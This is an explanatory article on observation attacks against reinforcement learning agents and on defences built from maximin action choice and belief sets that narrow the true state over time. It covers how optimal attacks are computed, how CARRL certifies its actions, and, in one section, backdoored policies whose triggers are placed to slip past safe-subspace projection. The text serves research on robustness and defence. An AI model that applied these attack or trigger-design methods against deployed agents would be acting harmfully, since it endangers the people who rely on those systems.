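# Maximin policies and set-valued beliefs against observation attacks in reinforcement learning

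## What is an observation attack, and what does each side know?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In an observation attack, someone alters the sensor reading, camera image or data packet that the agent uses to choose its next action, but does not change the world itself. For example, if an attacker falsifies a car's position reading, the car can hit a wall by taking an action that would have been right at the false position.

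Researchers have been developing these attacks, and defences against them, since about 2017. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) proposed a defence in which the agent uses its own history to narrow down the states it might really be in, then picks the action with the best worst case over those states. Understanding this defence and the later work that analysed it requires some standard vocabulary and an exact statement of what the attacker may do.

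### The agent's problem without an attacker

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the return, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at time step t.

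The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For a policy that picks one definite action in each state, it obeys

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Q(s′, π(s′)).

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid where the reward is −1 for an ordinary step, 10 for reaching the gold and −10 for reaching the bomb. The paper does not discount (γ = 1), but this example uses γ = 0.9 to show the arithmetic better. If the agent is two steps from the gold, stepping towards it gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell from which the next step earns 10, so the Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Stepping away leads to a cell three steps from the gold, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so the Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58.

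A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value at the state it observes, here the step towards the gold. Q-learning estimates these values from experience, and a deep Q-network (DQN) stores them in a neural network when there are too many states for a table. If the observed state is wrong, the agent can choose a terrible action even when its Q-values are perfectly accurate.

### What the attacker does

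For example, a robot in a corridor might have only one sensor, which reports its distance from the start. An attacker can shift that reading by up to half a metre, a limit called the attack budget, ε. When the robot is at 3.0 metres, the attacker can make the sensor report anything from 2.5 to 3.5 metres. If the robot's policy is to turn into a doorway once the reading reaches 3.2 metres, a false reading of 3.2 makes it turn 20 centimetres too early, into the wall.

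Every time step runs in the same order:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker sees s and picks a perturbed observation s̃ from an allowed set B(s).
3. The agent receives s̃ and acts on it.
4. The environment pays the reward for that action in s, and moves on from s.

The allowed set B(s) is usually the ε-ball, the set of all states within distance ε of s. When a state has several coordinates, most experiments measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). In a video game, the attacker may then change every pixel by up to ε. If brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is one brightness level. On the five-by-five grid, Venkatesh and colleagues let the attacker report the true cell or one of its neighbours, which gives it at most five choices.

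Distance is symmetric, so the true state must lie within ε of what the agent observes. If the corridor robot reads 3.4 metres and knows that ε is 0.5, its true position must lie between 2.9 and 3.9 metres, and it can't narrow that range from a single reading.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses the same model. The attacker adds a bounded shift to each coordinate of the controller's input, while the physical state evolves as usual. The bound applies to the raw readings, before any rescaling inside the controller, so the effect of the same ε can range from trivial to severe depending on the robot.

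*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes observation attacks from three other kinds. A state attack would physically push the robot, an action attack would corrupt its motor command, and a reward attack would falsify its score. "Robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a different problem, in which the agent sees the true state but the environment's dynamics may differ from what it expects (a slippery floor, say). Results about one of these problems do not automatically apply to another.

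### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard definition of this setting, the state-adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP plus a map B from each true state to the set of observations the attacker may show. The attacker is a function ν with ν(s) in B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)) instead of π(a|s). Rewards and transitions still depend on the true state s.

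Their toy example shows how much damage an observation attack can do. There are three states and two actions, stay and move on. In the first state, moving on gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0. In the other two, staying gives 1 and moving on gives 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks the rewarded action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. Suppose the attacker can report any of the three states. It reports the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The agent then picks the wrong action every time, and its value falls to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin keeps a value of 50, because the attacker's reports don't affect its choices.

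That example uses an unusually generous B, but a tight budget can be enough. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid exactly, using a table instead of a neural network, and let the attacker report only a cell adjacent to the true one. The agent reached its target easily without interference, but under attack it repeatedly walked into a trap. The failure came from the policy itself, since there was no neural network to be oversensitive to noise.

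### Finding the best attack is also an MDP

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. The attacker can then treat the agent as part of the environment, since each observation s̃ it feeds the agent leads to an action with known or learnable probabilities. The attacker therefore faces an MDP of its own.

- **States:** the true states s.
- **Actions:** the observations s̃ in B(s) that it may show.
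- **Transitions:** P̃(s′|s,s̃) = Σₐ π(a|s̃) P(s′|s,a). The agent acts on s̃, and the world moves from s.
- **Reward:** R̃(s,s̃) = −Σₐ π(a|s̃) R(s,a), the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.

The discount factor stays the same. In the three-state example, an attacker who shows the true state when the agent is in the first state gets −1, because the agent earns 1. If the attacker shows the second state instead, the agent stays put and earns nothing, so the attacker gets 0 and can repeat this forever.

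The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves this equivalence, and useful facts follow from it. A best attack exists under the same mild conditions as a best policy in any MDP, and the attacker never needs to randomise. The agent's value under the best attack also satisfies an equation of the familiar kind, with a minimum over observations where ordinary planning has a maximum over actions:

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) [R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)].

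Applying this equation repeatedly gives the exact worst case for a given policy when the problem is small. For large problems, the attacker can run any off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm instead.

The defender has less information than the attacker and also faces a harder computational problem. McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal attack takes polynomial time to compute, whereas computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard once observation attacks are allowed. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time.

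### The agent commits, the attacker answers

Most work on defence treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, a game with a leader and a follower. The agent leads by committing to a policy π. The attacker studies π and answers with the attack that hurts it most, ω(π). Writing V(s; π, ω) for the agent's value from state s under policy π and attack ω, a policy π* is a Stackelberg equilibrium if

V(s; π*, ω(π*)) ≥ V(s; π, ω(π)) for every state s and every policy π.

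This order of play deliberately favours the attacker. A policy chosen to do well against the strongest attack on it guarantees a minimum return against every attack within the budget, whereas a defence tuned to one known attack can be met with a new attack, which then requires a new defence. However, the definition requires one policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist, so Sun and Zheng aim for an approximate equilibrium.

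The attacker and the agent know very different things. Sun and Zheng, and later Venkatesh and colleagues, assume that the agent trains in a clean environment where the learning algorithm can read the true state, and that the agent loses this access when it is deployed.

| | Agent in training | Agent once deployed | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state s | yes | no | yes |
| Perturbed observation s̃ | yes | yes | yes, it chooses s̃ |
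| Attack budget ε | yes, or an estimate | yes, or an estimate | yes |
| Agent's policy | yes | yes | yes, in the strongest tests |
| Attacker's policy | only that of a simulated attacker | no | yes |

Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows about the victim's policy. Some need the victim's network and its gradients, while others only need to run the victim and watch what happens. The 2026 attack on robot controllers learns from recordings of safe behaviour, without the victim's parameters or any extra queries to it.

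### Why a partially observable MDP does not fit

The standard model for agents that cannot see the true state is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. An agent that knows these probabilities can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is from its observations, then choose the action with the highest expected return.

When the corridor robot reads 3.4, if ordinary sensor noise is equally likely to be anything up to half a metre in either direction, and all positions were equally likely beforehand, then every position from 2.9 to 3.9 is equally likely and their average is meaningful. But an attacker who knows that the robot turns at 3.2 saves its false readings for the places where a wrong turn does the most harm. If the turning point were 3.6, the attacker would move its false readings accordingly. The probabilities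 required for Bayes' rule therefore depend on the policy the agent is trying to choose, and the agent doesn't know them at deployment anyway.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP if the attacker stays fixed while the agent learns. They demonstrated this on the grid with the traps, where a standard POMDP solver found a policy with a small memory that almost cancelled the attack. But a new attacker could train against that policy, so the POMDP model fails if the attacker adapts. Solving a state-adversarial MDP in effect means finding a policy that holds up against every observation process that B allows.

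### The attacks in the experiments

Solving the attacker's MDP exactly is practical only on small problems, so experiments mostly rely on approximations. MinBest picks the s̃ that makes the agent least likely to choose the action that is best at the true state. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the observation in small steps that each lower some score, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ε-ball. PGD is a search method that papers pair with different scores, so two results labelled "PGD" may come from different attacks. Sun and Zheng minimise the true-state value of the action the agent takes, while Venkatesh and colleagues run ten steps with the MinBest objective on their continuous grid.

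MinBest and PGD use only the current step. An attacker that plans ahead can let the agent take a harmless action now if it leads to a worse outcome later. SA-RL (Zhang et al., 2021) learns such an attack by training a network directly on the attacker's MDP. PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2021), uses a learned "director" to choose which way to push the agent's choice of action and an "actor" to compute an observation inside the ε-ball that pushes it that way. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all possible images.

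An agent can score well under one attack and badly under another, so a good score shows only that the attacks tried so far did not work. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended DQN that scored a perfect 21 at Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. MinBest cut its average score to −10, and PA-AD cut it to −21, the worst possible. SA-RL left it at 20 because it had not learned a useful attack in the training time allowed. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, an agent trained for robustness kept an average reward of 2,511 under SA-RL but fell to −1,296 under PA-AD. These agents are five years old, but the same limit applies to tests of any defence.

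Venkatesh and colleagues train DQN attackers against frozen defenders. Some of these attackers are belief-aware, meaning they see the agent's current set of possible states as well as the true state. The attacker's MDP above was defined for an agent without memory. But when the agent's action depends on its history, the true state alone doesn't determine how it will react to a given s̃, so an attacker that ignores the agent's memory may miss the best attack.

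## How does the maximin rule choose an action, and what does it assume about the attacker?

The maximin rule takes the action whose lowest Q-value over the possible true states is highest. An agent that uses only its current observation s̃ has to treat every state within ε of s̃ as possible, so for this agent the rule is

π(s̃) = argmax over a of min over s̄ in B(s̃) of Q(s̄,a).

The symbol s̄ stands for a candidate true state, and "argmax" means the action that gives the largest value.

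### A worked example

Suppose the corridor robot can only be in three places, 2.7, 3.2 or 3.7 metres from the start, and ε is 0.5 metres. It can turn towards the doorway or stop and wait for help. The episode ends after one action, so each Q-value is the reward for that action.

| Action | At 2.7 m (beside the wall) | At 3.2 m (edge of the doorway) | At 3.7 m (middle of the doorway) |
|---|---|---|---|
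| Turn | −10 | 8 | 10 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robot is at 2.7 metres and the attacker reports 3.2. A greedy robot compares 8 for turning with 2 for stopping, so it turns and hits the wall, for a reward of −10. A maximin robot treats all three positions as possible, since each is within half a metre of 3.2. The worst outcome is −10 for turning and 2 for stopping, so it stops and earns 2, the most it could have earned at 2.7 metres.

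The maximin robot turns when it reads 3.7, because it can only be at 3.2 or 3.7, and turning earns at least 8 at either position. But when it is at 3.2 and nobody is attacking, it stops and earns 2 instead of 8.

Averaging over the ball fails in this example. At a reading of 3.2, turning has an average value of (−10 + 8 + 10)/3 ≈ 2.67, which beats 2, so the averaging robot also hits the wall. Venkatesh and colleagues object to averages because they mix a bad candidate state with harmless ones, while the attacker can pick the bad one. Unequal weights have the same problem as a POMDP, since the agent doesn't know the attacker's habits. Turning still beats stopping if the robot gives 2.7 metres a probability below about 37% and splits the rest equally, but an attacker who reports 3.2 only when the robot is at 2.7 makes the real probability 100%. Sun and Zheng mention the average case and the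 best case as alternatives that trade some robustness for efficiency. A robot using the best-case rule would also turn here, because 10 beats 2.

### The game objective and the per-step rule

The word "maximin" can also describe the whole contest between agent and attacker. The game objective is

max over π of min over ω of V(s; π, ω).

The whole-episode objective takes the minimum over attack policies of V, which counts the reward of the whole episode. In the per-step rule, the minimum is over the candidate true states for the observation at a single step.

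Sun and Zheng use the per-step rule as a practical substitute for solving the game. Earlier methods for leader-follower games solve a small game at the true state at each time step, which only works if both players know that state. A robot that reads 3.2 can't tell which of three small games it is in, so its response must work for all three. The per-step rule therefore replaces the unknown state with the worst one in the ball. Since the true state always lies in B(s̃), the chosen action's Q-value at the true state is at least its worst Q-value in the ball, however the attacker picked s̃.

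Still, the per-step rule doesn't solve the game. In the doorway example, the maximin robot earns 2 from every position under the worst report the attacker may send. The greedy robot earns −10 at 2.7 metres, 2 at 3.2 metres and 10 at 3.7 metres, where it turns no matter what the attacker reports. To guarantee 10 from 3.7 metres, a robot with one fixed action per reading has to turn at readings of both 3.2 and 3.7. A false reading of 3.2 then makes it turn into the wall from 2.7 metres. So no fixed policy is best from every starting position, which is why the Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist.

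Sun and Zheng note that if the agent knows how likely each starting state is, there is a policy with the best expected value under attack. For a robot that starts at 3.7 metres 90% of the time and at 2.7 metres otherwise, the greedy policy averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, compared with 2 for maximin.

Longer episodes add another difficulty, because a Q-value depends on an assumption about how the agent will act at later steps. In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, where the attacker may report any state, always taking the rewarded action has a value of 100. Q-values learned without an attacker give a single wrong action a value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, because they are based on the agent knowing the true state from the next step onwards. Either action is wrong in some state, so both have a worst case of 99 and the rule produces a tie. But the attacker can hide the true state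 at every step. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it stays at every step, and from the first state it earns 0 forever. Sun and Zheng try to address this by simulating the attack while the agent learns its Q-function.

### Why the worst-case state can be 2ε away

The attacker can move the observation up to ε from the true state, and the agent then considers every state within ε of the observation. The worst-case state can therefore lie up to 2ε from the true one. For example, if ε is 0.5 metres, the robot is at 3.7 metres and the attacker reports 3.2, the robot stops because it might be at 2.7, a metre from its true position.

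How much this costs depends on how quickly Q-values change between nearby states. Let L be the most that any action's Q-value can change per unit of distance. Write a for the maximin action and a* for the best action at the true state s. Then

Q(s,a) ≥ min Q(s̄,a) ≥ min Q(s̄,a*) ≥ Q(s,a*) − 2εL,

with both minimums taken over s̄ in B(s̃). The first step holds because s is in the ball, and the second because the agent chose the action with the highest minimum. The third holds because no state in the ball is more than 2ε from s. On the Q-function's own figures, then, one maximin choice loses at most 2εL.

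This limit is useful when Q-values change gradually. With L = 4 per metre and ε = 0.5, the loss is at most 4. Near the doorway, the value of turning jumps by 18 over half a metre, so L is 36 per metre and the limit rises to 36. The largest loss in the table is only 8, when the robot stops at 3.7 metres.

### CARRL, the earlier version without memory

The maximin rule is older than Sun and Zheng's paper. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) built it into a defence called CARRL, and *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added further guarantees and experiments. CARRL is an add-on for a DQN already trained on clean observations. At run time, a separate module uses the network's weights, the current observation and an assumed ε to replace the greedy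 action with the maximin action. It keeps no record of earlier observations.

With a table of Q-values, the agent can look up the minimum. A ball of continuous states contains infinitely many points, and finding a neural network's exact minimum over them is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for a robot that must act in real time. CARRL instead computes a lower bound, a number that can't exceed the true minimum.

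1. It starts with an interval for each input, from s̃ − ε to s̃ + ε. The budget can differ between coordinates, because a position and an angle have different units, and it can be zero for a coordinate that the attacker can't touch.
2. It carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. The networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If a unit's input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the unit acts as a straight line over that interval.
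3. If the input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, CARRL encloses the unit's bent response between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 3 the slope is 0.75, the lower line is 0.75z and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1).
4. The lower bound on each Q-value is now a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, w·s + c. Its minimum over the box of possible inputs is w·s̃ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|.

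For example, with weights 2 and −1, c = 0, an observation of (1, 1) and budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the sum at the observation is 1. The attacker can lower it by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.6.

CARRL then takes the action with the highest lower bound. This may not be the exact maximin action, because the bound can be looser for one action than for another, and the bounds get looser as ε grows. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that gives tighter bounds. In collision avoidance, the two methods picked the same action on more than 99% of steps when the assumed ε was below 0.1. On a small pole-balancing network, computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

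CARRL also returns a certificate with each action, which limits how much better the best action at the unknown true state could have been. The certificate is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound for the chosen action. When the doorway robot reads 3.2 and stops, the certificate is 10 − 2 = 8. The real loss is 0 if the robot is at 2.7 metres, 6 at 3.2 and 8 at 3.7. The certificate relies on the network's Q-values being correct, and Everett and colleagues explicitly assume that training has reached the optimal Q-function. It therefore doesn't certify the return of an agent under attack at every step, as the tie at 99 shows.

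CARRL recovered much of the lost performance in simulation. In the pole-balancing task (maximum score 200), an attack with a budget of 0.075 cut the undefended agent's score to 105, and CARRL brought it back to 200 with an assumed ε of 0.1. In another task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian whose position the attacker falsified. CARRL reduced collisions. The reward rose as the assumed ε increased to about 0.1 and fell sharply above about 0.2. With an assumed ε of 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even when nobody was falsifying its observations.

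The same researchers tested CARRL on Atari Pong, letting an attacker draw the ball up to seven pixels too low. CARRL checked every ball position from the observed one up to its assumed limit, and scored best when that limit roughly matched the attacker's. Besides ε, this defence used the fact that the attacker only moved the ball downwards.

These attacks were fairly weak. The attacker in both papers assumes a greedy agent and looks for the observation that would make that agent take the worst action. In pole balancing and collision avoidance, it approximates this observation with a single gradient step. The experiments therefore don't show how CARRL would do against an attacker who knew about the maximin rule and adapted the attack to it.

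Maximin without memory did badly in later tests. On a continuous grid with ε = 0.5, Sun and Zheng trained an agent with their full method, then replaced its belief set with random samples from the ε-ball. Its average score fell from 176 to −71. In Pong with ε = 15/255, a similar change gave −21, the worst possible score. Venkatesh and colleagues tested a memoryless version on their own continuous grid, where it averaged −26 and −28 against two attackers matched to the defender. These scores were lower than those of ordinary greedy Q-learning, which averaged −21 and −18 against its own matched attackers.

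These agents had learned with pessimistic targets, so their results don't directly test CARRL's combination of a cleanly trained network and a maximin choice. But the results suggest that a whole ε-ball is often too large to be useful. If the ball contains, for each action, a state where that action is disastrous, the rule can only pick the action with the least bad worst case, and the agent may never make progress. Sun and Zheng shrink the ball by using the agent's history to rule out states.

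### Does maximin need fewer assumptions?

Sun and Zheng write that maximin makes "fewer assumptions about attack behavior" than the backdoor defence in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a policy before publishing it. The policy works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations and causes it to take harmful actions.

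Bharti and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the resources to train a new policy and must clean the observations instead. The defender runs the policy in a trigger-free environment and finds the main directions in which the observations vary, which span the "safe subspace". The defender projects each later observation onto this subspace, which removes any component perpendicular to it. For example, if clean observations vary only from left to right, projection removes a trigger that shifts them upwards but not one that shifts them to the right.

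The projection of a triggered observation s + Δ is the projection of the clean observation s plus the projection of the trigger Δ. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, so its projection is zero. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) restates two further conditions. The triggered observations must have a bounded average size, and the backdoored policy must be Lipschitz, meaning that its action probabilities change at a bounded rate as the observation changes. Under these conditions, the cleaned policy comes within a chosen distance κ of the best possible return. The number of clean interactions required grows in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴κ²), where D is the number of dimensions of the state, so halving κ requires four times as many.

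Other defences depend on different knowledge. Adversarial training adds attacked observations to the training data, so it needs a particular attack to generate them. Lütjens and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives no guarantee and often fails against more sophisticated attacks. Bayesian filtering, as in a POMDP, needs known observation probabilities.

| Defence | What it requires of the attack | What else it depends on |
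|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Real attacks resemble the ones used in training | Enough training against them |
| Bayesian filtering | Each observation has a known, fixed probability in each true state | A correct model of the environment |
| Safe-subspace projection | The trigger lies outside the safe subspace, and triggered observations have a bounded average size | Clean observations and a Lipschitz policy |
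| Maximin | The observation lies within ε of the true state | A trustworthy Q-function |

Sun and Zheng's claim is fair in a limited sense. Inside the ε-ball, the one-step guarantee holds whatever method or pattern the attacker uses, even if the attacker adapts to the agent. But maximin also makes assumptions that projection doesn't. It requires a hard limit on every change and a Q-function that the attacker hasn't corrupted. Projection can remove a very large change if it points in the right direction, and it can protect someone who has downloaded a policy from an untrusted source. Sun and Zheng themselves say that it is difficult to define a worst case for backdoor attacks.

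### Triggers inside the safe subspace

The subspace assumption proved easy to break. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested the projection defence on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. Bharti and colleagues had used a small white square in the corner of the screen as their trigger, which looks like nothing in the normal game. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing brick. Missing bricks are common in Breakout, although the rules made this particular gap practically impossible.

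Projection removed the white square but not the gap, and the agent's score didn't recover. Adding more clean samples or changing the number of dimensions made little difference. The cleaning procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent. Vyas and colleagues call the subspace condition an implicit assumption, but Bharti and colleagues state it in their abstract. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that an attacker can easily choose a trigger the theorem doesn't cover.

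Maximin with a small ε wouldn't cover the missing brick either, because removing a brick changes a few pixels by far more than 15/255, the largest change Sun and Zheng allow in their Atari tests.

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how the projection defence fails as more of the trigger falls inside the safe subspace. They studied programs that control mobile networks, using recorded network measurements with 160 dimensions and a 20-dimensional safe subspace. Their four backdoor attacks were TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Q-Incept, from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), plants the backdoor by adding false transitions to the stored training data.

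When the researchers confined the triggers to directions outside the safe subspace, projection restored 100% of the lost return for all four. This follows almost directly from the algebra, since they had removed the part of each trigger that projection can't delete. The researchers then let the triggers alter the measurements the policy relies on.

| Attack | Share of the trigger's size outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by an autoencoder |
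|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one was trained only on clean measurements, so its reconstructions left out most of each trigger's effect. That makes it a promising repair. However, the guarantee that Uddin and colleagues take from Bharti and colleagues applies to projection, and their attackers didn't design triggers to survive the autoencoder.

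### What maximin still assumes

The agent needs a correct ε, or at least an upper bound on it. An upper bound keeps the agent safe, but a loose one can make it useless. Suppose the doorway robot assumes 0.4 metres when the attacker can shift its readings by 0.5. At a reading of 3.2 it rules out being at 2.7, turns and hits the wall. If it assumes 1 metre instead, it treats the position beside the wall as possible at every reading, so it always stops.

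It's also unclear how ε would be chosen in practice. Sun and Zheng justify the limit by saying that the attacker has restricted abilities and needs to avoid detection. But someone who controls a data packet can write any number into it, so unless a separate check rejects larger changes, a small ε is an assumption about how the attacker behaves. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude attacks that change an image's meaning and fall outside the ε-ball, including some that use image-generating models.

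Ordinary sensor noise can exceed the limit too. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so covering every possible error would require an infinite ε. Everett and colleagues suggest an ε of two standard deviations, which covers the true value of one measurement about 95% of the time. With four independent measurements, all four errors stay within their limits about 83% of the time, so over hundreds of actions the true state will often fall outside the ball the agent assumes.

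The rule also assumes that the attacker changes only the agent's observations, not the environment. If someone makes the floor slippery, the true position may still lie inside the ball, but the Q-values are for a floor that isn't slippery. Allowing for false observations can still help against such attacks. When Everett and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who deliberately tried to collide with the robot, allowing for errors in the pedestrian's position reduced collisions. However, reward improved less than it did under false observations, and the certificate doesn't apply to this kind of attack.

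Finally, the method needs a clean training environment or an accurate simulator. Sun and Zheng list this as a limitation and suggest learning from recorded data, possibly including poisoned data, as future work. If an attacker has tampered with training, the agent can search the right ball and still choose a harmful action, because the Q-values it compares are wrong.

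## How does an agent narrow down the true state by intersecting sets over time?

The agent can rule out some states in the ε-ball because it knows its earlier observations and actions as well as its latest reading. If a robot was somewhere between cells 4 and 8 and then moved one cell to the right, it can't be at cell 4 now, even if its latest reading allows it. Sun and Zheng use this reasoning to maintain a belief set, M, of the true states still consistent with all observations and actions so far. The maximin rule then takes its minimum over M instead of the whole ball.

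### The update

The belief starts as the ball around the first observation, M₀ = B(s̃₀). After an action a, the agent updates it in two steps.

1. It propagates the belief by collecting every state that the action could have led to from a state in M. This gives M′ = {s′ : P(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in M}.
2. When the next observation s̃₁ arrives, it keeps only the members of M′ that also lie in the new ball. This gives M₁ = M′ ∩ B(s̃₁).

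Suppose a corridor has numbered cells and the attacker can shift the robot's reading by up to two cells. The robot starts at cell 4, moves right one cell per step, and receives the readings 6, 6 and 4.

| True cell | Reading | Cells the reading allows | Cells the previous belief allows | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 to 8 | any | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 to 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 |

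The third reading is off by two cells, but the robot can combine it with earlier readings to work out exactly where it is. A robot without memory would have to consider all five cells from 2 to 6.

Venkatesh and colleagues start from the set of all states instead of the first ball. The decisions are the same because intersecting that set with the first ball gives the first ball. If the agent knows more about where it starts, it can begin with a smaller set. A robot that knows it starts at cell 4, and whose moves never fail, can work out its position by counting steps, so false readings can't mislead it.

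On a small grid, the agent can do the update exactly by checking every state in M against every possible next state. Sun and Zheng consider this infeasible when states are continuous and high-dimensional, because sets of such states are hard to intersect, so they use learned approximations instead.

### Why the true state stays in the set

A belief is sound if it always contains the true state. The exact update is sound, by induction.

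At the start, the attacker must pick s̃₀ within ε of the true state s₀. Distance is symmetric, so s₀ lies in B(s̃₀), which is M₀. Suppose the belief contains the true state s at some later step, and the environment moves to s′ after the agent takes action a. This transition happened, so P(s′|s,a) > 0 and s′ is in M′. The attacker must again pick an observation within ε of s′, so s′ is also in the new ball, and therefore in the intersection.

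The proof holds for any attacker that stays within ε, including one that knows the agent's policy, Q-values and current belief. Such an attacker can affect how fast the belief shrinks and which wrong states remain in it, but it can't remove the true state. Sun and Zheng left open how to design attackers that exploit or manipulate the belief, and Venkatesh and colleagues later took up this problem with their belief-aware attackers.

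Without further assumptions, no smaller set would be sound. Every state in the current belief has a predecessor in the previous belief, and so on back to the start. Each state therefore lies at the end of a path that the agent could have followed, with every observation within ε of the path's state at that step. An attacker could have sent the same observations along that path, so the agent can't rule the state out.

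The proof relies on the allowed sets being symmetric. If they aren't, the agent must replace B(s̃) with {s : s̃ is in B(s)}, the set of states from which the attacker could have sent s̃. In the Pong test of CARRL, for example, the attacker could only draw the ball too low, by up to seven pixels. If it draws the ball at height 45, the true height could be anything from 45 to 52. An agent that used B(45), the heights at which the attacker could draw a ball that is really at 45, would search from 38 to 45 and miss any true height above 45.

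### How much the attacker gives away

In the corridor, each action moves the robot by the same known distance wherever it is. This is called pure translation, and it allows an exact formula for the width of the belief.

Let dᵢ = s̃ᵢ − sᵢ be the attacker's offset at step i. The robot can bring an old reading up to date by adding the distance it has moved since. Its true position has changed by the same distance, so the updated reading is still wrong by dᵢ. At time t, the reading from step i therefore places the robot between sₜ + dᵢ − ε and sₜ + dᵢ + ε. To intersect these intervals, the robot takes the highest lower end and the lowest upper end:

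Mₜ = [sₜ + max d − ε, sₜ + min d + ε].

The width of the belief is the difference between the two ends:

width = 2ε − (max d − min d).

In the example, the offsets were 2, 1 and −2. The width was 4 after the first reading, 4 − (2 − 1) = 3 after the second and 4 − (2 − (−2)) = 0 after the third. (A belief of width 4 contains five cells, since both ends count.)

The formula depends only on how much the offsets vary. The robot can detect variation because its updated readings disagree, but it can't detect an error that all its readings share. If the attacker adds 1 every time, the robot reads 5, 6 and 7 while it is at 4, 5 and 6, and the belief always contains five cells, however long the episode lasts. But if the attacker uses both +ε and −ε, the robot can work out its exact position.

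Correct readings also have a constant bias, of zero. So in an open corridor, a robot that nobody is attacking never narrows its belief. A long history of correct readings wouldn't have made the doorway robot any less cautious at 3.2 metres.

Ordinary noise is much more informative than either. If the offsets are independent and equally likely to be anything between −ε and ε, the average width of the intersection after n readings is 4ε/(n + 1). After nine readings, that is 0.4ε, a fifth of the original 2ε.

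An attacker can also leave the readings accurate until just before an important decision. If every offset has been 0 and the next one is +ε, the width of the set drops from 2ε to ε, so the false reading halves the robot's uncertainty before the decision the attacker is targeting. But the attacker still chooses which half of the set remains, and here every wrong candidate lies to the right of the true position.

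With the ℓ∞ norm, the same formula applies separately to each coordinate of a position. An attacker who varies the east–west error and keeps the north–south error constant reveals only the east–west position.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested constant biases on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500. They shifted the observed angle and angular speed of the pole by −0.05, 0 or 0.05 each, which gives nine possible biases. Under the worst of the nine, a greedy agent averaged 179, while the same network with a sound belief and the maximin rule averaged 429. They also tested an attacker that looked one step ahead and chose the most damaging of the nine biases anew at every step. The greedy agent scored 403 against it, so the worst constant bias did far more damage than this attacker did.

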